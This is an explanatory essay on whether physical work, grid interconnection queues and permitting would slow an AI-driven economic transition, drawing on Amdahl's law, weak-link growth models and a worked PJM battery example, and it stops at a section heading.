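# Would energy supply, permitting and construction time slow a transition driven by AI?

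## What makes a project take as long as it does

A transition driven by AI is a large, fast change in the economy that starts because AI can do most mental work cheaply and quickly. Economists, engineers and forecasters disagree about how fast it could happen. Much of the disagreement is about work that is only partly mental, such as building power stations, transmission lines and factories, getting permits, and running drug trials. These take years today. Some of that time is spent on thinking, which AI can speed up. How much the remaining time would slow a transition depends on how long it is and whether anyone can find a way to avoid it.

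AI now does much of the mental work in software and a growing share in research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Physical projects still take years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what would follow if AI could replace human researchers, estimates that a new power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, excluding any permitting delays.

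Scientists already notice the mismatch. About 44% of those surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, so the survey may have included too many frequent users of AI. If so, both the hours saved and the backlogs are probably smaller among scientists at large.

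### The four parts of a delay

Any delay splits into four parts. The physical minimum is the time that physics, chemistry or biology requires, such as the time concrete takes to cure or a disease takes to run its course. The legal minimum is the time that a law or rule requires, such as a comment period or a required follow-up. Queueing time is time spent waiting for scarce capacity, such as a study slot, a turbine, a trial site or a crew. Desk work is the analysis, design, drafting and review within the project, and it is the only part that AI can do or speed up directly.

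In a made-up example, a family adds a kitchen to the back of its house, and the job takes 40 weeks from first sketch to finished room.

| Part | Weeks | What happens | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 8 | An architect surveys and draws, an engineer checks the beams, a planning officer reads the application | Faster thinking |
| Legal minimum | 3 | Neighbours have a fixed period in which to comment | A different rule |
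| Queueing time | 21 | The application lies in a pile (5), the builder finishes other jobs (10), a crew of two does what a larger crew would do sooner (6) | More officers, builders and hands, or fewer people ahead in the line |
| Physical minimum | 8 | Foundations cure, mortar sets, plaster dries | A different way of building |

The last item counts as queueing time, even though the crew is at work, because a larger crew would finish sooner. Four bricklayers are faster than two, for example, and adding more helps until they get in each other's way. The physical minimum includes only the time that extra workers couldn't remove, and the rest comes from a shortage of workers.

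"Permitting" usually covers both the time a planning officer spends reading an application and the five weeks the application sits in the pile. Software that reads applications would shorten the reading immediately, and it would also shorten the wait if reading is what keeps the officer from the next file. AI could therefore clear a queue for someone's attention, but it would not shorten a queue for bricklayers until robots can lay bricks.

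Legal minimums can be short and still firm. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 calendar days ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites this rule as an example of a rigid schedule. Analysing the data faster doesn't shorten the notice period, but lawmakers can change it, unlike the time concrete takes to cure.

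### Amdahl's law

The standard way to work out how much a project gains when only its desk work gets faster comes from computing. In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that running many processors in parallel would not make computers vastly faster. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on managing data, and that this work seemed to have to run in sequence. He concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

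The formula that now bears his name is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part gets, and S is the speed-up of the whole, which is the original time divided by the new time. If the original time is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s.

A 60-month project that is 40% desk work has 24 months of desk work and 36 months of everything else. If AI does the desk work 100 times faster, the 24 months shrink to about a week and the project takes a little over 36 months, so S is about 1.7. The first tenfold gain in desk-work speed saves 21.6 months, the next tenfold gain saves about two, and all further gains combined can save only about one more week. After the first two gains, cutting one month from a queue therefore saves more time than any further speedup of desk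 work.

If AI can speed up a share p of a project's time, the whole project can go at most 1/(1 − p) times faster, and p varies widely between projects. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, considers a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total. For commercial aviation, Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that AI could speed up perhaps 30% of the bottleneck. That limits the gain to about 1.4 times, because people still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and replace fleets. Both shares are rough guesses, and Duraisamy calls his analysis simplistic. A software project that was 95% desk work could in principle go 20 times faster.

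These cases differ partly in how people check a result. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, which is also desk work. Hall notes that to check a predicted protein function, a laboratory has to build the protein and test it in a living system.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law describes a fixed list of steps that follow one another. Real projects are looser than that, and people can rearrange them.

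Some steps can overlap. The family can order its windows while its application is waiting for review. When steps overlap, the finishing date depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, and p has to mean the share of that chain's time spent on desk work. This can make AI less useful than the formula suggests. If half of the 24 months of desk work took place while the project was waiting for a transformer, speeding up that half would not make the project finish sooner. Overlap can also shorten the project if AI lets a builder safely prepare the site before the design is complete.

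People can also skip steps or do them differently. The family could order factory-made timber panels and avoid much of the wet mortar and plaster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to do this in research: scientists could replace some physical experiments with simulations, reanalyse existing data, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the few experiments most worth running. To the extent that this works, AI shortens the part of the project that the formula treats as fixed. If better design removed a third of the 36 months in the example above, the project would take about 24 months, and S would rise from 1.7 to about 2.5.

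According to a comment in the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an excellent choice of experiments can make up for slowness in running each one, but "a chain can't be as strong as its strongest link". That seems right for any step that nobody can skip. Working out which steps those are requires knowledge of drugs, turbines or permits, which Amdahl's Law doesn't provide.

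AI also adds work, because someone has to check what it produces. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking.

### Latency and throughput

Building faster can mean taking less time from start to finish on each project (lower latency) or finishing more projects per year (higher throughput). Suppose a country completes ten power plants a year and each takes five years, so fifty are under way at any time. If the country starts twenty a year instead, its throughput will eventually double to twenty a year, with a hundred under way. But each plant still takes five years, so for the first five years the country completes no more plants than before.

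Extra capacity often goes into doing a bigger job rather than finishing the same job sooner. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported on three engineering simulations that his group at Sandia National Laboratories had run on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, which under Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up to roughly 110 to 200 times. The group measured more than 1,000 times because they had made the problems bigger to suit the machine. Gustafson argued that people who get a more powerful computer seldom run the old problem in less time. They use a finer grid and take about as long as before. Amdahl's formula remains correct for a job of fixed size, but Gustafson objected that the size is rarely fixed.

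If desk work cost an engineering firm almost nothing, the firm would probably compare hundreds of designs instead of three and bid for more contracts. Its clients would get more and better bridges, but they might still wait years for each one.

When one stage of a project produces more, the wait at the next can even grow longer. For example, if an office receives and decides 100 applications a year and has 50 waiting, a new applicant waits six months. If AI then makes applications easier to write, and 150 arrive each year while the office still decides 100, after two years 150 are waiting and a new applicant waits a year and a half. The scientists' growing stock of untested hypotheses is a similar backlog, and the queues for grid connections are a far more expensive one.

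For a transition as a whole, latency largely determines when the expansion begins to show, and throughput determines how big it gets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on this distinction when it allows for fixed lags of a few years between more AI research effort and faster technological progress, since such lags would delay the acceleration but not cancel it. That is reasonable for a single wave of projects, but less so when each wave has to wait for the one before, as when a factory makes the machines for the next factory. The lag then recurs in every round, so it limits the rate of growth as well as delaying its start.

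### Slowing AI and slowing its effects

Bottlenecks could slow the improvement of AI itself or its effects on the physical economy, and people often conflate the two. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by a contributor to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, distinguishes them. The first kind includes computing power, and the second includes regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both seriously will expect a loop lasting decades, in which AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy (chip factories included) and uses the proceeds to improve again. In the scenario, the first kind does not prevent rapid progress, because AI speeds up its own research on roughly the computers that already exist. After a year or so, there is a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that has otherwise hardly changed, and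 building times and permits start to matter only at that point.

METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

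METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but the tests run on computers, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power. So even AI research includes a step that thinking cannot replace. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* challenges the AI 2027 scenario on these grounds. One possible answer, which appears in the comment about chains, is to define each milestone in the scenario by the AI's weakest relevant skill, so that no slow human task is left over. Even then, experiments would still take time to run on the chips.

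How fast AI improves and how fast it changes the rest of the economy are partly linked, because AI runs on physical things. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that some researchers expect physical processes in hardware research to hold AI back even after AI has automated all the desk work in its own development. A late chip factory or a data centre without power would slow both the improvement of AI and its use, whereas a late drug trial would delay the drug but barely affect AI's progress. It is therefore quite possible for AI to improve very quickly while hospitals, grids and housing change at closer to their present speed.

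## The economic argument that the slowest steps set the pace

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of one project when its desk work gets faster. Economists reason in much the same way about a whole economy, where the steps are tasks such as designing, digging, nursing and inspecting, and the total is everything a country produces. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nearly everything people produce takes some physical work and some legal approval, and nobody can leave these out.
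2. Better thinking cannot stand in for them. A thousand excellent designs for a bridge carry no traffic.
3. Physical work and legal procedures improve slowly.
4. Once thinking is cheap, therefore, output can grow only about as fast as physical work and legal procedures improve.

The argument is valid, but each of its premises has some exceptions. A comment period, for example, stops being essential if legislators repeal it. Good design can replace some building work, as when timber panels replace wet plaster. Some physical work, such as manufacturing, has also become much faster. Supporters and critics of the argument mostly disagree about how large these exceptions are and how soon they will matter.

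### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to change the world quickly but accepts much of the argument. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots helps little once the planes have run out. He suggests asking of any task how much being smarter would help, and over what period. He lists five things that hold progress back when intelligence is plentiful.

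| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Experiments in a dish instead of on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead | Very little |
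| Constraints from humans | Rules for clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Better-run trials, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | The speed of light, the least energy that erasing a bit requires | Nothing |

The time cells take to grow is a physical minimum, and the time trial rules require is a legal minimum. Chaos is a different kind of limit because it restricts how good an answer can be, however long anyone waits. The list has no separate entry for queueing time, though the air force without planes is a good example of it. This omission matters because waiting for scarce capacity can easily take longer than anything else in a project.

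Amodei expects most of these limits to slow progress a lot at first, then less as AI finds ways around them. He thinks some delay will always remain, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what nobody could have deduced. But they can keep increasing the number of experiments they run side by side. This is why he can accept all five limits and still forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

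Readers have objected from both sides. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because it sees human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints as bigger obstacles than Amodei does. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. The commenter has a point, since a list of obstacles doesn't prove that nobody can get round them, but getting round one also takes time. For example, a laboratory that wants to replace animal tests with cell cultures first has to show that the cultures predict the results of animal tests, and it needs animal results for the comparison.

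### Speed limits between invention and everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on people and organisations. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use the methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society), and argue that each stage has its own speed limit.

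Invention can be slow because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, and because computing power costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on this point least. They say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace is not evidence against it.

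Innovation is slow, they argue, where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the real world well enough. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data to improve the software. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive. Much useful knowledge also exists only in employees' heads, and societies rightly restrict experiments on people. Narayanan said in a World Bank talk: "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing."

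Narayanan and Kapoor's main example for diffusion is electricity. Factory owners saw little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Little of that delay came from physics or law. Part of it came from the time it took someone to think of the new layout, and AI might have thought of it sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that firms could only learn the new methods by trying them.

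Their evidence on AI itself is dated. They cite a finding that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Two years later, nearly half of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues used AI every day. Use at work has probably grown a lot since 2024, at least in jobs done on a computer.

The two authors expanded on the point in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down, because earlier technology had already made them efficient. The steps that do slow it down tend to be hard to speed up because of regulation or other outside constraints. US air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. They conclude that an AI system cannot overcome such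 obstacles by improving its own design. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

### How weak links limit a whole economy

Amodei's list and the three speed limits explain why progress might be slow, but they don't give a growth rate. To estimate one, economists need a rule for how the outputs of different tasks combine.

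Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed at about 2% a year over that period. The explanation in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links. His standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed.

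Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned the idea into a model of the US economy. They published the version described here in March 2026 and warned that the numbers might change. Its core is a formula for total output Y:

Y = ( Σ aᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, aᵢ is its weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, both exponents are negative, so a task with very high output adds almost nothing to the sum. A task with very little output makes the sum very large, which pushes Y towards zero. Every task is therefore essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

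Suppose there are only two tasks, design and building, with equal weights. Both start at 10, as does total output. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5 and AI raises design to 1,000, total output rises to 19.8. Even unlimited design would raise it only to 20. If σ were 1, the same hundredfold increase in design would raise output to 100, and further increases in design could raise output without limit. So the premise that thinking cannot replace physical work depends heavily on the value of σ.

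Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers. Those studies mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but their estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks in response, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. The other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. If σ is below one, people spend a smaller share of their income on something when it becomes very cheap, because it can't replace everything else. The share of US business income going to computer owners rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. That fits an elasticity below one for computers as people have used them so far, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can do jobs ordinary software never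 could.

### Unlimited software and Amdahl's law

Jones's best-known example is software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. If every task that software does today became infinitely productive and everything else stayed the same, how much richer would the country be? With s as the share of output that goes to the improved tasks, Jones and Tonetti derive

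new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, the outer exponent equals one and the right-hand side becomes 1/(1 − s). For software, s = 0.02, which gives 1/0.98, so unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer. At their preferred value of σ = 0.3, the gain is less than 1%.

The expression 1/(1 − s) has the same form as the ceiling in Amdahl's law, with a share of output in place of a share of time. The match also holds for finite gains. At σ = 0.5, making the improved tasks k times more productive multiplies output by 1/((1 − s) + s/k). The two match because at this elasticity the formula adds up the reciprocals of task outputs, just as the durations of a project's steps add up to its total length.

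Jones and Tonetti also work out the effect of automating all cognitive work, meaning everything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume half of all pay goes to such work, which makes s about one third.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (s = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
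| 1 | No limit | No limit |

At σ = 0.3, the estimated gain from unlimited cognitive work is 18%. Many people would find that surprisingly low for an economy with free lawyers, engineers and accountants. Two simplifications help explain the low figure.

The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, but the people who used to do cognitive work would presumably do something else. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the output of those tasks would rise by 50%, and total output would rise by nearly 80% instead of 18%. That assumption is generous, because few accountants could immediately work as electricians, though some would learn.

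Another problem is that shares of output measure how much people pay for a task, and a cheap step can still delay everything that depends on it. A permit may cost very little compared with the power plant it allows, yet delay the plant for years. Prices reflect scarcity when buyers can bid, but developers usually wait in line for permits. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what faster permits would be worth.

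### One model, two very different futures

The software example considers a single change to a fixed set of tasks. Over decades, machines take over more tasks, and Jones and Tonetti argue that most past growth came from this shift. They estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in US private business rose from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023. If machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950 but had improved just as much, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because the tasks people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

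They then simulate the future. In their model, more automation raises output, some of which pays for research, and research yields ideas that improve machines and allow more automation. They run this loop with two sets of numbers.

In the first case, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, in which machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration.

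In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth in the model speeds up without limit. The simulation also begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is more useful as an outer bound than as a forecast.

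If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth does not explode in either future. It speeds up for a while and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the historical case, nobody could tell from growth rates during the next 75 years whether people will always have to do some of the tasks.

Both runs assume that the money firms invest turns into working machines immediately, without the construction time, queues and permits that physical projects face. The slowness in the historical case comes entirely from tasks that people still do. Adding construction time would slow both runs further, and it would matter most in the fast one, where a three-year delay would span a large part of the acceleration.

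One of Coey's objections to the model, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), is that it assumes a new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real firms would aim their research at their bottlenecks, where the returns are highest. This is a good objection, but past firms had the same incentive, and the data already reflect their efforts. For the objection to hold, AI would have to make research on bottlenecks unusually productive, and it would help most with bottlenecks that new ideas can relieve. Research could produce a cement that cures faster, for example, but it could not shorten a comment period that the law fixes at 60 days.

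Coey also points out that the model has machines and people but no digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies invest in AI. Slow growth in human labour is the main constraint in the simulations, so digital workers could ease it. That seems right for work done at a screen, but digital workers can't lay bricks without robots, and they need chips and electricity. AI might still help people with physical tasks, but the model leaves this out too because it has either a machine or a person do each task. An electrician who gets good advice through an earpiece may finish sooner, even if no machine can do the wiring.

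Coey's broadest objection is that AI may have changed the numbers Jones and Tonetti took from historical data, such as how much an extra dollar of research yields. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. In their defence, the second simulation allows for a sharp break with history, and electricity and computers, which must also have looked like breaks at the time, did not lift growth above 2%. Coey concedes that suggesting changes is much easier than building them into a model.

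The historical estimates are also less precise than they look, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated in different years. If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The dates in the simulations depend on these judgements, although the general idea of weak links does not.

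### When the weak link is physical

The weak links in these simulations are tasks that people do. Jones and Tonetti mention sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that general-purpose robots will arrive around the end of this decade and take over whichever of those tasks growth requires. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case of a later draft of the Jones and Tonetti paper. Bayesian Investor still expects weak links after 2030, but thinks they will be things like energy.

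The elasticity still matters once the weak links are no longer human labour, although Bayesian Investor also argues that it doesn't. If electricity is the scarce input, much depends on how easily a data centre or a steelworks can manage with less of it. Robots would change how quickly the weak link improves, because people can build power plants faster than they can raise and train more people. Jones also allows for weak links other than human labour. Slides for a February 2026 talk by Jones list supply chains during Covid-19 and the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

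*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) separates cognitive work from physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks people find hard, such as algebra, are easy to automate, while many they find easy, such as picking up a cup, are hard to automate. In Bara's numerical example, computing power grows by about 22% a year, and matching an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as matching an hour of cognitive work. AI then takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

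The 80-year gap between the two dates depends on rough guesses. If computing power doubled every year instead, the dates would be about 3 and 27 years away. If physical work needed only a million times as much computing, the second date in Bara's own example would come more than a decade sooner.

Bara's model is also much gentler on growth than the Jones and Tonetti formula, because most of its results use an elasticity of exactly one:

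Y = A · X_c^(1 − β) · X_p^β

X_c is cognitive work, X_p is physical work, β is the weight of physical work, and A is general productivity. If β is one half, computing grows by 22% a year and physical work doesn't grow, output still grows by about 10% a year, so physical work halves the growth rate without capping output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal shares, even unlimited cognitive work could only double output, and any further growth would have to come from physical work. Both versions start from the fact that AI is better at thinking than at handling things, and whether this slows growth or nearly stops it depends on the elasticity.

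Even in this model, "physical" means work that people do with their hands. In the numerical example, enough computing power eventually automates all of it, whereas Bara's main results also cover a case in which no amount of computing can automate some essential physical tasks. Neither case includes robot manufacturing, concrete or waiting lists. *GATE* (2025), a growth model that the research group Epoch AI built, comes closer in some respects. It includes limits on energy and adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing or other equipment quickly. Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land. But it doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. Each model therefore contains a different part of the argument, and none of them shows what happens when AI makes cognitive work abundant but construction remains slow.

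A sceptic could reply that physical limits haven't stopped long-run growth in the past. Land, metals and fuel were as essential in 1880 as they are now, yet US income per person still grew about 2% a year for 150 years, roughly a twentyfold increase. People found new deposits, used less material in each product and switched to alternatives. An elasticity that looks low over one year can be much higher over thirty, because people have time to redesign things around whatever is scarce.

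Past growth gives reason for optimism about how rich people can eventually become, but less about how quickly. At 2% a year, an economy takes 35 years to double, which leaves plenty of time to open mines and replace power stations. At the 30% that Bayesian Investor expects, it doubles in under three years. If a power plant takes one to three years to build, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, the economy could go through most of a doubling while a single plant is under construction. Input-output estimates, which are based on what each industry buys from the others, address whether industry could grow that fast at all.

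### Weak links in research

All of these models rely on new ideas to remove weak links, but the economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that research has weak links of its own. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reports that he applies Baumol's cost disease to research. When some activities become cheap and others don't, the others take up a growing share of the total cost and increasingly set the overall pace. For example, if AI can write the literature review and the code but can't run the experiment, experiments end up accounting for most of the cost of research.

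Benjamin Jones measures the importance of each research task by its share of research costs, much as Charles Jones and Tonetti do for tasks in the whole economy. In a hypothetical case, if AI made tasks that account for 30% of research costs infinitely productive, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, research output would rise by at most about 43%.

Scientists' own accounts fit this argument fairly well. In the survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while roughly 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works 45 hours a week and puts all the saved time into more of the same research, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The speed-up is smaller after subtracting the time spent checking the AI's work.

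Science can speed up even as backlogs grow. A laboratory that tests 20 hypotheses a year learns more by choosing them from 500 candidates than from 50, provided someone can identify the good ones. Testing can also keep up in some places, as it did for the quarter whose backlogs shrank, perhaps where a test is a computer simulation or where AI helps to discard weak ideas early. The survey shows where work is piling up, but it doesn't measure discoveries, so it can't be used to estimate how much faster science as a whole is moving.

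*Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 growth model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if tasks are automated fast enough. This resembles the faster simulation by Jones and Tonetti, where weak links delay explosive growth by decades but don't prevent it. In a laboratory, automation at that pace would have to include growing cells and running and repairing instruments, and someone would have to build the robots for this work.

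## Connecting a power plant to the grid

Forecasters who expect robots to take over physical work still list energy among the remaining weak links. In the US, before a company can sell electricity from a new power plant, a regional grid operator has to work out how the plant would affect the surrounding lines, and someone has to pay to strengthen any lines that need it. The interconnection queue is the list of proposed plants waiting for a grid operator to assess these effects and approve the connection.

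The queue to connect to the US grid held 2,061 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data that the American Public Power Association summarised. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. All existing US power plants total about 1,320 GW, according to the laboratory's previous edition of the data (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025, *Queued Up*), so the queue is about one and a half times as large as the whole fleet. Developers will never build most of it. Of the capacity they applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%.

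Plants that get built take much longer than they used to. In the regions with data, Berkeley Lab's median time from requesting a connection to starting operation was more than five years in 2025. Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026), a summary from a business association that wants faster connections, gives 60 months for 2025, up from 20 in 2005. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from the company that collects Berkeley Lab's data, gives 5.5 years for 2025. All these figures come from incomplete records, because the laboratory had no start date for about a quarter of the plants now running. But Berkeley Lab's earlier edition also shows the typical wait rising, from 22 months for plants finished in 2008 to 55 months for those finished in 2024.

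### One battery's way through the queue

PJM operates the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states, including Maryland. Batteries join the same queue as power plants because they also feed electricity into the grid. The energy company RWE plans a 500-megawatt battery in Maryland called Fourth Quarter, the largest project in its batch according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*.

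PJM studied Fourth Quarter together with 305 other projects. Modo Energy (2025) reports that all the requests in this batch were made between April 2018 and October 2020, and that 84 projects had agreements by late November 2025. The table shows each step for the batch, with study times from PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The first row describes PJM's newer application round, using *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), and the last row gives the national median for plants finished in 2024, from Rand and colleagues.

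| Step | Who does what | How long | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer secures land, pays a deposit and files technical data, and PJM checks them | About 3 months from the closing date | Desk work |
| Wait for the studies to begin | PJM works through its backlog and changes its rules | 40 to 70 months | Mostly queueing time |
| Three impact studies | PJM's engineers calculate the effect on the grid | 120, 183 and 152 days | Desk work |
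| Facilities studies | Engineers design the new grid equipment in detail | 136 and 152 days, during the second and third phases | Desk work |
| Decisions and agreement | The developer stays or leaves, then signs a contract | About 7 months in all | Legal minimum and desk work |
| Upgrades and construction | The utility strengthens the grid, and the developer gets permits and builds | 35 months | All four parts |

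In an impact study, engineers add the proposed plants to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line would overheat or the voltage anywhere would leave its permitted range. They repeat the check with individual lines out of service, because the grid has to keep working when one fails. If they find a problem, they choose a remedy, such as a larger transformer or a rebuilt line, and divide its estimated cost among the plants that make it necessary.

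After each of the first two studies, developers see their share of the cost and decide whether to stay. Those who stay to the end sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets out who builds and pays for what.

At that point the utility still has to order and install its equipment, and the developer still needs land-use permits, a buyer for the power, a loan and a construction crew. The median time for this stage was 11 months for plants finished in 2007 and 35 months for those finished in 2024. It was longest in California, where the typical solar project since 2018 took more than four years after signing. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to finding buyers, getting permits and waiting for new transmission lines. Standalone batteries tend to be quickest, so Fourth Quarter may well take less time than the median.

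### Why one withdrawal delays everyone else

Each study has to assume which other plants will be built. In a made-up example, four proposed plants would together overload a line, and rebuilding it would cost $120 million, or $30 million each. One developer loses its site and withdraws. The other three now owe $40 million each, which is too much for one of them, so it withdraws too. The remaining two would owe $60 million each if the line still needed rebuilding, but two plants might not overload it. Engineers must rerun the model to find out, and the new result could also become wrong if it leads another developer to withdraw.

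The later a developer withdraws a plant, the more work is wasted. Rand and colleagues found that, of the 2024 withdrawals with a known stage, more than a third came during the facilities studies or after the plant had reached the agreement stage. Of the agreements that developers signed between 2000 and 2021, 36% had ended in withdrawal by the end of 2024.

MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US, allows about a year from the start of the first study to a signed agreement, with roughly 100, 105 and 60 days for three study phases and 108 days to negotiate the contract. In practice the process takes three to four years, according to *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025), a MISO manager's talk to a conference of grid engineers. Westphal explained that developers had dropped out late from the 2019 to 2021 groups, so MISO had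 to restudy the remaining plants before it could process later groups. Only about 20% of MISO's applicants reach an agreement, so a study that assumes everyone ahead in the line will build includes many plants that won't be built.

Restudies are desk work, but most of the delay they cause falls on others waiting in the queue. A restudy that takes three months adds three months to the wait of every later group that depends on its result.

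### Study time and waiting time

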